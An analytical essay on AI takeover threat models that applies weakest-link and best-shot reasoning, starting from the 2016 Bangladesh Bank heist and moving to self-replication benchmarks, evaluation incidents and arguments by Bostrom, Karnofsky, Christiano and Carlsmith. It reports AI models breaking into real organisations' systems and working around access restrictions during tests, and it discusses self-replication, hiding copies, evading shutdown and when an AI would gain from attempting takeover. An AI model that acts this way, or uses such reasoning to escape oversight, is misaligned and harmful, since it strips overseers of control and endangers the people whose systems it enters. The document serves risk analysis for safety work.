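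In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, and ordered payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the theft to a hacking team sponsored by the North Korean government, though these are charges, not a conviction. The theft involved more than hacking, although it looked like a purely technical crime.

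The thieves sent 35 orders worth about $951 million, according to The Daily Star. The New York Fed blocked 30 of them, worth $850 million, and paid the other five, worth $101 million, as Fortune (2016) reported from an internal Bangladesh Bank document. Of the $101 million, $20 million went to Sri Lanka and came back. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), filed in a lawsuit against the Philippine bank RCBC and others, gives the remaining loss as $81,001,662.12. The thieves therefore got about one dollar for every twelve they ordered. SunStar gives a total of 70 orders worth $1.94 billion, but if the thieves sent orders twice, this probably counts them twice.

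The hacking part of the plan worked. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reports that SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, authenticated the orders as genuine. If the stage had been "send payment orders that look real", hacking alone would have been enough. But the thieves needed money they could spend, so they also depended on banks to pass it on and people to withdraw it.

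The $20 million order is close to a natural experiment on this point. The hackers had the same access for that order as for the others, and the New York Fed paid it. Staff at the Sri Lankan bank then noticed that the payee's name was misspelled and the sum unusually large, and they sent the money back. The thieves got nothing from the order, even though the hacking had worked, because the receiving bank did not cooperate.

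The transfers to the Philippines went through. Bangladesh Bank alleges that the hackers "needed a bridge" between the New York account and the Philippine casinos where the money disappeared, because international sanctions prevented North Koreans from moving it through banks on their own. Five RCBC accounts in fictitious names had been open for almost nine months, and four of them received stolen money. The complaint also alleges that RCBC staff put a hold on the accounts, but senior managers lifted it about 45 minutes later, which allowed tens of millions of dollars to leave.

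These are one side's claims. Radio Free Asia's *Bangladesh Sues Philippine Bank Over $81 Million Cyber Heist* quotes RCBC's lawyer as saying the bank had nothing to do with the theft. It also reports that a former RCBC branch manager was convicted of money laundering and that her lawyer called her a scapegoat. A New York court later refused to dismiss Bangladesh Bank's suit and, according to The Business Standard's *Reserve heist*, considered RCBC's account and cooperation essential to the theft. But that ruling came before any trial, and New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026) shows the case was still in progress in March 2026.

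Whether RCBC's managers were accomplices or merely careless, the thieves needed accounts that accepted the money and people who withdrew it. The plan required both cyber access and other people's cooperation, and an analyst looking only at the break-in would have missed the need for cooperation.

It is unclear which route secured the cooperation. The gate included money if helpers worked for a share of the proceeds, and persuasion if bank staff believed a false story. If either would have been enough, the gate was cyber AND (money OR persuasion), and the theft did not need all three routes. This case therefore does not prove that large thefts need all three.

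The steps also had to happen in order and before a deadline. The thieves sent their payment orders on a Thursday evening, just after Bangladesh Bank closed for its Friday and Saturday weekend, and RCBC was closed for a holiday the following Monday. Nearly all the money had left the four accounts by Tuesday 9 February. The same withdrawals a week later might well have failed, because the victims would have had time to ask for the money back.

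Luck affected how much money got through. According to Bentley, the New York Fed first rejected 35 orders because they lacked required information, and the thieves corrected them and sent them again. The Fed then stopped 30 because they needed a sanctions review, and nobody judged them potentially fraudulent until afterwards. A person close to Bangladesh Bank said that some of the false names on the orders the Fed paid also appeared on orders it refused. The case shows the plan's structure well, but with slightly different checks the thieves might have got several hundred million dollars or nothing, so it is poor evidence about the plan's chance of success.

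In a letter quoted by Fortune (2016), a US House committee said that Bangladesh Bank's systems appeared to be the "weak link". Defences were lowest there, and breaking into those systems was the strongest part of the thieves' plan. The thieves' own weak link was moving the money, which was easier because Philippine laws against money laundering did not then cover casinos. Caparrós and Finus include measures against money laundering within the European Union among their examples of weakest-link goods. The same reasoning applies between countries elsewhere, because stolen money can go wherever the rules are loosest.

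An analyst could find a hidden need for more than one route in a plan like this by following the stolen money until the thief can spend it, and asking who has to accept it at each handover. The answer may depend on the payment system. If thieves could hold and spend the money without a bank's help, hacking alone might be enough.

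## Early stages: obtaining money and computing power and staying in operation

In the invented two-stage plan, any one route was enough to obtain computing power. At first sight, this best-shot structure seems right for real AI systems too. Staying in operation seems to have a weakest-link structure, because the system has to keep its computers supplied, avoid notice and prevent an effective shutdown at the same time.

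The evidence only partly supports each description. Obtaining a little computing power is probably best-shot, but each way of doing it requires several steps in sequence, and until recently most models failed at least one. Staying in operation needs several things together, though perhaps not all three of money, hacking and persuasion.

### Renting, taking or being given computers

Small amounts of computing power are cheap. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, puts the rent of one A100, a chip used to run AI models, at $1–2 an hour. One A100 was enough to run several of the models tested. At $2 an hour, a month's rent is about $1,460, so a system could complete a small version of this stage with very little money. Models in the study also broke into servers and installed working copies of a model there,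 which avoids rent. People may also hand over resources without much persuading. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets, and that models are becoming more persuasive.

The system can rent computers, take them or be given them, and it seems to need only one of these routes, so they form an OR gate. Whichever route it uses, it also needs its weights, the very large file of numbers that is essentially the trained model. A company that keeps its best model private keeps that file on its own servers, so to run elsewhere, the system has to get its weights out. The structure is therefore weights AND (rent OR take OR be given).

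The system may also be able to avoid that step by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Air and colleagues found that in a minority of the successful runs, agents downloaded public weights instead of copying the ones on their own machine, although nobody had suggested it. However, a system that switches to a public model will usually lose some ability, and the replacement may not share its aims.

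Renting computing power also takes more than money. RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of self-replication tests, covers passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The money branch of the plan needs persuasion too if a person does the checking, but may not if software does.

The type of gate also depends on how much computing power the plan requires. Air and colleagues price two H100s, a more powerful chip, at $5–8 an hour. At that price, 10,000 of them would cost roughly $220–350 million a year. A customer that large would probably have to negotiate with a few big suppliers, and a theft on that scale would be hard to miss, so a stage that is best-shot for one chip could easily require both money and cooperative suppliers for 10,000. The system might instead combine rented, stolen and borrowed machines, in which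 case the plain sum fits better than an OR gate.

A payment that seems necessary can turn out to be avoidable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which the company's Claude models accidentally had internet access, although their instructions said they had none, and broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one test, the model Mythos 5 tried to get an email account, which required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, and it tried several ways of raising money to buy one, all of which failed. Then it found an email provider that didn't require a number. An analyst who saw only the failed attempts might have concluded that the step required money.

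Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists similar behaviour, in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Because these obstacles were small, the cases are weak evidence about large purchases, but they are good evidence that an analyst should look for a free alternative before labelling any small payment as necessary.

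### How evaluators divide the early stages

In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a threat model called rogue replication. According to Air and colleagues, it defines agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *The Closing Window* (2026), which draws on METR's work, lists the abilities involved as acquiring computing power, copying weights to new servers and adapting to shutdown attempts. These abilities cover most of the first two stages of a takeover plan.

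Two leading developers have since given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, divides replication into 20 tasks in four domains: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto that computing power, and persisting there. The first three mainly concern obtaining resources, and the fourth concerns staying in operation. On the 11 tasks the institute has tracked over time, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%.

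The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep their access to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows a similar pattern for two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored highly on obtaining computing power and less consistently on the other tasks.

An average score of 60% is a poor guide to whether a model could do everything in sequence. If a model had an independent 60% chance of success in each of four domains, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4). If its chances were instead 90%, 90%, 30% and 30%, the average would still be 60%, but it would complete all four only about 7% of the time. The real scores were uneven, so the average probably overstates the models' ability to complete the whole sequence.

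The number of attempts also matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when one success in ten tries was enough. That standard is fair for filling in an online form, but generous for a step where the first failure alerts somebody.

The UK AI Security Institute cautioned that its tasks were simplified and that models were unlikely to self-replicate in real conditions. Two months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that loss of control would require systems to use many abilities together, in sequence and over long periods, which the systems of the time could not do. Both judgements came before the first test that combined hacking and self-replication in one run.

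### Single steps and whole chains

Air and colleagues ran that test in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a named server and install a complete, working copy of a model on it. A run counted as successful if the copy answered requests. The researchers had built the servers themselves, each with one easy weakness and no active defences.

| Model | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy on it |
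|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which is reasonable for a measure of ability. The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. The Claude models could not access their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen. Their results therefore do not cover copying a private model off its developer's servers.

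Claude Opus 4.5's runs are a good example of a hidden AND gate, because every step had to succeed and a test of hacking alone would have given the model full marks. It took control of the server every time but left a working copy in only 6 of 37 runs, so better hacking could not have raised its success rate. Most of the failures came at the last step, when only 23% of the copies it had started went on to answer requests. A bottleneck of this kind can disappear within one model release. For Opus 4.6, which came out three months later, that step worked 85% of the time, and the whole chain's success rate rose fivefold with no improvement in hacking.

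A chain of steps can fail even when no single step is very hard. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had an average pass rate of 85% across the nine steps the researchers recorded, but finished only 9 of 47 runs. The biggest loss came when one agent handed the job over to another. After the handover, runs usually failed because the model ran out of working memory or file transfers took too long. The researchers distinguish these causes from limits on the model's abilities.

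Air and colleagues then had the copies attack new servers. The success rate for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. This one success shows that such a chain is possible under these conditions, but not how often it would succeed.

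The researchers had helped by naming the target, making sure it had chips that could run the model, and leaving login details where real websites rarely keep them. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with suitable chips that the models can reach and break into. In the accident at Anthropic, one of the models scanned about 9,000 real targets before it broke into one company's application, which gives a rough idea of the search involved. Vulnerable servers that could also run a large model are much rarer.

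Broader hacking tests show a similar gap between single steps and chains of steps. The UK AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through in order. In one range with nine milestones, 2025 models increasingly reached the easiest of the first three but rarely reached the other two, even though the Institute scored each milestone separately.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations, did significantly better on multi-step attacks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, emphasised that the model was still weaker on complex chains of steps than on isolated tasks, and that the Institute could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

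Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The index mainly measures how well models exploit known weaknesses. An attacker also has to find the weaknesses, and Mythos Preview's gain in that skill was less clear.

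After Mythos Preview's release, 21 organisations together reported 262% more serious flaws in May than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so higher spending may explain much of the rise. If so, money can partly replace skill in finding weaknesses, because it lets a weaker model search more places. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

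Individual benchmarks show the difference between single steps and complete attacks more directly. Mythos Preview came close to the maximum on Cybench, a set of 40 self-contained hacking challenges. On CyScenarioBench, which counts only attacks completed from start to finish, it scored 29.2%. Its successor Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's ranges, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. Later models have probably scored higher.

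High scores on individual steps are consistent with low scores on whole chains. A model that succeeds at each of 24 steps 95% of the time will complete all of them only 29% of the time (0.95^24). If it can try each step twice, its chance of success rises to 99.75% per step and about 94% for the whole chain. This example is only a sketch, because real steps differ in difficulty and their failures are not independent. It suggests that a long chain is a serious obstacle mainly when failure has serious consequences, for instance because a defender notices the first attempt and closes the way in.

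Each of these chains succeeds only if every step does, and all its steps use the same route. The chains show that hacking is harder than the scores on separate tasks suggest, but not that obtaining computing power also requires money or persuasion.

### Money from hacking and money from work

The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank needed other people to turn their payment orders into money they could spend. Cryptocurrency removes some of that need. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench tests models on 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. The model receives a contract's code and must find and exploit the flaw in a simulation. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview succeeded on every vulnerability tested.

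An analyst should therefore hesitate to treat cyber access and money as independent. A system that hacks well may be able to fund itself, and its money score then partly repeats its cyber score. However, the test is easier than real theft because every contract in it was known to have an exploitable flaw. A real thief would also have to find sellers who accept cryptocurrency, or exchange the cryptocurrency through a business that may check its customers.

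The system may not need a regular income. A single theft of $100,000 would rent one A100 at $2 an hour for more than five years. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would use up the same sum in three or four hours, so a system of that size would need either very large thefts or a steady business.

There is much less evidence about whether AI systems can earn money honestly. The leading models did well on RepliBench's simplified tasks of obtaining money and computing power, but Mythos 5 tried and failed to get enough money to pay for a phone number, though this was a single incident in which it was pursuing another task and soon found a free alternative. Neither result shows whether a system could keep a business profitable for months while paying suppliers, satisfying customers and hiding who was in charge. Such a business might well need persuasion throughout, so the hacking results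 don't help predict whether a system could run one.

### What people still supplied

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes a group of human attackers who used Claude to carry out intrusions against about 30 targets, including major technology companies. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own, as AI News reported, and people stepped in at four to six critical decision points per campaign.

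The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did. It doesn't mean the plan was 80–90% complete without people, because under an AND gate a single missing step is enough to stop an attack. According to eSecurity Planet, the human contributions included reviewing the weaknesses Claude had found and approving the removal of data.

These contributions may not be equally necessary. The attackers may have kept approval as a form of control, and the attack might have gone ahead without it. Review is harder to remove if some of the model's findings were wrong and only a person could tell which. Nobody ran the same campaign without people, so the removal test is inconclusive here. People did supply the campaign's purpose and an organisation that could use the stolen data, neither of which depends on hacking skill. The attackers also depended on access to Claude, which Anthropic could take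 away.

The later cases at Anthropic involved no human attackers, but people still provided almost everything the models needed to run. The company's October 2026 account describes four kinds of unintended action by the models during tests and internal use, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and running commands on a server through a basic software flaw. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July.

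In these cases the company supplied the computers, the task and the internet connection. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which took only a single decision. The incidents are therefore useful evidence about individual obstacles, such as a fee or a login, but they provide very little evidence about how a model would manage if it had to keep itself running.

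### Staying in operation

A system needs a continuing supply of computing power, which it loses if the rent is unpaid, the owner reclaims the machine or the host changes their mind. It must also avoid an effective shutdown, whether by concealment, by resilience (having too many copies to remove) or by protection from people with authority. Resilience or protection could keep it running even if everybody knows about it. The stage therefore requires supply AND (concealment OR resilience OR protection).

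An AI system at this stage needs to perform several functions, such as obtaining computing power and staying hidden, but it may not need several routes to do so. It might rent computing power, steal it or find a willing host. A very good hacker might run on stolen machines, hide there, and need neither money nor persuasion. The choice of route still affects the other functions. Theft makes concealment harder because someone else pays for the stolen machine and may notice the extra load. Renting attracts less attention as long as the bill is paid, but it requires money and an account that passes the seller's checks. A system that is good at only one route can probably stay in operation for a while, but one with two or three has more room to recover when a route fails.

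At first, an AI probably has to stay hidden. While it is a single copy on a single server, anyone who finds it can switch it off, and it may have no one to protect it. Once there are many copies, one surviving copy may be enough to keep it in operation. Air and colleagues point out that people cannot contain a spreading agent at one point and have to disable every copy.

More copies do not always help, though. Suppose each copy has an independent 90% chance of going unnoticed for a month. If investigators have to find 20 copies separately, at least one will almost certainly survive. But if finding one leads them to all the others, every copy has to stay hidden, and the chance of that is 0.9^20 = 12%, compared with 90% for a single copy. Defenders who can trace one copy to the next therefore change this stage from an OR gate, where one hidden copy is enough, to an AND gate, where all of them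 must stay hidden.

The best direct assessment of this stage is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, and to make it robust against security and monitoring. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

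That result fits the difference between the two stages well. Agents inside an AI company already work on its computers, so people have largely completed the first stage for them, but the agents lacked the ability to stay in operation. METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months, so the finding may already be out of date. The companies could also redact information or withdraw without public notice, although METR stands by its conclusions.

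Evidence on concealment is mixed. Anthropic discovered the break-ins during its tests only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. It contacted the three affected organisations in late July 2026, and the two it could reach at first had not noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The intrusions went unnoticed even though, according to a later Anthropic assessment, the models had never tried to conceal evidence of their actions or to coordinate with other agents. In one case, however, a public software registry's security systems automatically removed a harmful package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems.

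Brief intrusions are also much easier to miss than a system that runs continuously. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) predicts that early power-seeking will leave obvious traces in some cases, but that more capable agents may learn to leave fewer. Air and colleagues note that copying a model involves large file transfers and heavy chip use, which defenders can in principle detect. They also note that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. This difference is alarming, but it matters only if the system keeps finding suitable servers, which the experiment did not test.

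*Signals in the Noise* states, based on the UK AI Security Institute's work from 2025, that current agents cannot yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. A month earlier, Air and colleagues had shown a complete chain of replication, but with prepared targets. The claim is therefore too strong for laboratory conditions, though it may still hold outside them.

*The Closing Window* argues that shutting down a dangerous model able to replicate and adapt could be extraordinarily difficult, partly because the most advanced models are small enough to run on computers that no authority monitors. The argument is plausible, but no measurements support it yet. It also assumes that the model keeps its access to such computers. A hidden system has to survive every month, and if its chance of doing so stays at 95% as it grows, it has only a 29% chance of lasting two years.

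The gates and confidence levels below are inferences from this evidence. The confidence levels are for whether the right gate was chosen, not whether current systems could pass it.

| Function | Likely gate | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights to run | OR: its own weights or a public model | Air and colleagues saw agents both copy and download public weights; they did not test theft of private ones | Moderate |
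| Obtaining a little computing power | OR across the three routes, with a chain of steps inside each | Low rental prices; copies installed on prepared servers; agents that already work on company computers | Fairly high |
| Obtaining a lot of computing power | Sum of several sources, probably with money AND suppliers' cooperation | Rental prices and general reasoning | Low |
| Obtaining money | OR: theft or work, but the system must also be able to spend it | Simulated thefts reviewed by Epoch AI; little evidence on long-term earnings | Low |
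| Keeping computers supplied | OR across the three routes, for as long as the plan lasts | Weak results on persistence from the UK AI Security Institute; one decision by Anthropic cut off web access | Moderate |
| Avoiding shutdown with few copies | Concealment is necessary, by whichever route provides it | METR found small rogue deployments plausible but not highly robust ones | Moderate |
| Avoiding shutdown with many copies | OR: concealment, resilience or protection, unless one copy leads to the rest | Short replication chains in the laboratory; the argument in *The Closing Window* | Low |
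| Staying in operation as a whole | AND of supply and avoiding shutdown, but probably not of all three routes | Follows from the definition of the stage; no long-term test of a system that relies on one route | High for the two functions, low for the routes |

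## Later stages: overcoming resistance and holding power

A system might get through the early stages without anyone noticing. After that it has to gain people's cooperation and physical means, overcome resistance and hold power. At each stage, people may find out what it is doing and try to stop it. No AI system has done any of this, so an analyst has to rely on arguments, experiments in persuasion, and the history of people seizing power.

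A system would have to buy weapons, take control of them, or persuade the people who operate them, so weapons are not a fourth route alongside money, hacking and persuasion. Threats count as persuasion here, although they work only if the system seems able to carry them out.

### Help from people and machines

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that also writes about risks from AI, lists several ways a system could get people to act for it: paying them, promising them wealth or power, deceiving them, appealing to their ideology, or blackmailing them. For a single ordinary task, such as moving equipment into a warehouse, any one of these would probably be enough, so the system could use either money or persuasion alone. The person hired may not know or care who the employer is.

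Hacking gives an AI system control of machines rather than people. 80,000 Hours cites Stuxnet, a virus that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges that weren't connected to the internet, and a 2016 Russian hack that caused blackouts in Ukraine. Cyber access alone can be enough for this kind of damage or disruption, which an attacker may need to cause only once. Production, such as keeping a power station running, also requires a workforce to deliver fuel, replace worn parts and leave the attacker connected, until robots can do the maintenance.

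In the invented two-stage plan, running an industrial site without the owners' consent required all three routes. A system that bought a site through a front company would not need to get around the owners or hack the controls, and it could hire the staff. Money alone might then be enough, at least while the staff and the authorities had no reason to object. Whether this stage is weakest-link depends a good deal on whether the system can act through a business that looks legitimate.

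*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, says that AI systems trying to avoid shutdown would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers and factories undisturbed. Human allies could rent or buy it for them, and because people would officially own or rent the property, the authorities might struggle to recognise the danger. The systems could also hide their work on a company's own servers, or make a deal with a government. Any one of these routes might be enough for a modest start, which suggests an OR gate. Karnofsky offers them as speculative examples, though, and an ally who knowingly hides an AI system from the police is taking a much bigger risk than someone who moves boxes.

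### Changing opinions and recruiting accomplices

Recent trials show that AI systems can change people's stated opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive version moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. Roughly 40% of the effect remained among participants contacted again a month later. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, more than tailoring messages to the individual did.

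AI models sway voters less in places where people have already made up their minds. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that supported one of the 2024 presidential candidates. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar trials in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points.

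These are large effects by the standards of political advertising, but recruiting an accomplice is a different task. The participants had volunteered for a study, risked nothing by changing their minds, and usually answered within minutes. An accomplice has to act, probably many times, and could go to prison. Friends, colleagues and the police will also give them reasons to stop. But a real system could choose its targets, work on one person for months, and add money or threats, none of which the trials tested. The trials are therefore weak evidence about recruitment in either direction.

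The number of people the system needs to persuade probably matters more than a small gain in its persuasiveness. Suppose a plan requires ten particular officers, and each has an independent 40% chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is about 0.01%. Raising each officer's chance to 50% makes success about nine times as likely, but still only about 0.1%. If the plan instead needs any one of a thousand people, and each has an independent 1% chance of agreeing, at least one will almost certainly agree.

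The second case is best-shot only if refusals are harmless. If each person approached is as likely to report the system as to help it, and the first report ends the plan, the chance of finding a helper first is at most 50%, however many people the system can approach. The useful figure for recruitment is therefore the ratio of acceptances to reports, which opinion trials don't measure.

### Whether one exceptional ability is enough

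In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that a single great strength can be enough for a takeover. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system that starts with one may be able to acquire others. For example, a system that is good at AI research might be able to build the social skills it lacks.

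Using a strong skill to improve a weak one works only if it can be done before the deadline, and the same is true of hiring staff instead of persuading them. Suppose a stage requires level 6 in both cyber access and persuasion, and a system scores 9 in cyber access and 1 in persuasion. If it can use stolen computers to improve its persuasion by one point a month, it will be ready in five months. If people discover it in the third month, its persuasion will still be below 6, and the stage will have been weakest-link. The argument is strongest for a system that can improve quickly and in secret, and much weaker for one that has to practise on people who might notice.

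The argument also depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of a superpower as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system better at hacking than all human experts and their software combined could plausibly get whatever else it needed. But a system that is merely better than any individual hacker would still have to contend with everyone working on defence, and the argument barely covers that case.

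The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the guide quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom points out that human brains are only somewhat larger and more complex than those of our nearest relatives, yet made us far more powerful. Davis replies that the much bigger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. His objection applies to every route, because it concerns how far intelligence translates into results.

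One participant in the reading group worried about an AI system that traded its way to a significant share of the world's wealth. Another answered that people would close the stock markets before they tolerated such dominance. The prediction may be wrong, but the reasoning is sound, because money is useful only as long as other people honour it. A rich system can buy a great deal while nobody objects, but perhaps very little once governments freeze its accounts. People can also resist hacking by disconnecting machines and resist persuasion by not listening, but a few banks and regulators acting together can't shut off either one. Money alone is probably the least promising of the three routes for overcoming open resistance.

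Kaj Sotala argues that a system can be dangerous without being superintelligent if it has the "crucial capabilities" for doing great harm. Sotala concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good the system has to be at these depends on the defences it meets, so the same system might be a much more serious threat to a poorly prepared world than to a well-prepared one.

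This is a persuasive case for a best-shot structure, but the top event is a catastrophe rather than a takeover. Bostrom calls an advantage large enough to dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala adds a lesser one, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours article points out that in an open war today, an AI system would need electricity and people would not. A system with one crucial capability could cause a catastrophe but be unable to keep itself running afterwards.

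Sotala also describes how an AI system could avoid resistance altogether. A company might keep the system officially confined and use it only for advice, but if the advice had never been wrong, nobody would want to risk their job by going against it. The system would then be in control without having hacked or bought anything. Persuasion through earned trust could be enough, though only until the system asked for something that made people reconsider.

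### Very large numbers of AI systems

Karnofsky argues that AI systems would not need any superhuman ability to take over, because there could be so many of them. He assumes systems that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using a published estimate of both amounts, he calculates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies then earned money and rented more computers, their number could reach billions.

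The calculation depends on an estimate of how much more computing power it takes to train a system than to run it, and on the copies running on the developer's computers. A system that escaped to a few stolen servers would have neither as many copies nor the head start. The argument applies best when the systems are still inside the company that built them, or when people have already spread them through the economy.

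*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) starts from that second situation, in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most code, make most trades, and would fight any war. People can no longer follow the details, so AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A single system that misbehaves is not much of a threat, because the others will stop or report it. The danger is that they all have the same fault and act on it together.

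Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup. As long as each AI system expects the others to side with people, it does better by behaving well than by rebelling, so they all behave well. If they come to expect a rebellion to succeed, joining it becomes the better choice. A war, some other shock or a few early defections could cause that shift. Christiano calls these outcomes plausible and puts their likelihood in the tens of percent. In 2023, Christiano thought people would probably cope if every system trained by deep learning turned against them at once, but AI systems have since become far more capable and more widely used, so that view is now less reassuring.

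In both accounts, the limiting factor is agreement among the AI systems. Money, hacking and persuasion matter less because people have already handed over what the systems would have used them to obtain. This handover changes the later stages more than an improvement in any single skill would. If the police, the army and the power companies can't work without AI systems, organised resistance requires at least some of those systems to stay loyal, so people are the ones who face an AND gate, where every requirement must be met.

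Karnofsky uses a similar argument against the hope that a balance of power among many companies and governments would protect everybody. A balance helps if the AI systems follow their various owners, but not if they cooperate with one another against all the owners, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AI systems compared with that of people. Neither author shows that the systems would cooperate.

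### If takeover is not easy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that the classic arguments depend heavily on the premise that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success, by a wide variety of methods. If so, the details of what a system wants hardly matter, because even a mild ambition could make takeover worthwhile, and a system unwilling to use one method could use another.

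If takeover is harder, the system has a real decision to make. Carlsmith's framework asks how good success would be for the system, how bad failure would be, what it could get by behaving well, how likely success is, and how strongly it objects to the methods required. Leaving that last factor aside, the comparison is simple to write down, in symbols that are not Carlsmith's own. Let S be the value to the system of succeeding, F the value of failing and B the value of its best peaceful alternative. It gains by trying only if its chance of success p satisfies

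p > (B − F) / (S − F)

With S = 100, F = 0 and B = 20, the AI should try if its chance of success is above 20%. If people could offer it a better deal, raising B to 80, it would need a chance above 80%. Making failure worse also raises the threshold, to 60% if B is 20 and F is −100.

Every extra requirement in the plan affects both sides of this comparison, because it lowers p and makes the system's inhibitions matter more. Suppose training has made a system unwilling to deceive people. That reluctance stops the whole plan if this stage can't be done without deception, but it protects nobody if the system can overcome resistance by hacking alone. The reluctance also has to be reliable, and Carlsmith notes the standard worry that a clever system will find some variant of the forbidden act that its training didn't cover.

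Low odds of success don't guarantee good behaviour either. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to gain from staying peaceful, so B may be close to F. Sotala describes AI systems that each fear a more capable rival and rebel early, knowing they will probably fail, because waiting would make their odds even worse. If takeover is hard, there will probably be fewer attempts, but some failed attempts could still kill a great many people.

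### What coups depend on

Coups are the best available evidence on whether force alone overcomes resistance. Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. About half failed, even though the plotters typically had positions inside the army or government and thought their chances were good enough to risk their lives.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), explains the outcomes of coups as a coordination problem. Most officers care less about who wins than about being on the winning side and avoiding a fight with other soldiers, so each tries to do what he expects the others to do. Plotters succeed by making their victory look certain, which is why they head for the broadcasting station. Senior commanders succeed more often than junior ones because they can call meetings and give orders that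 create this impression. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) takes a similar view and adds that a few battalions have been enough where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

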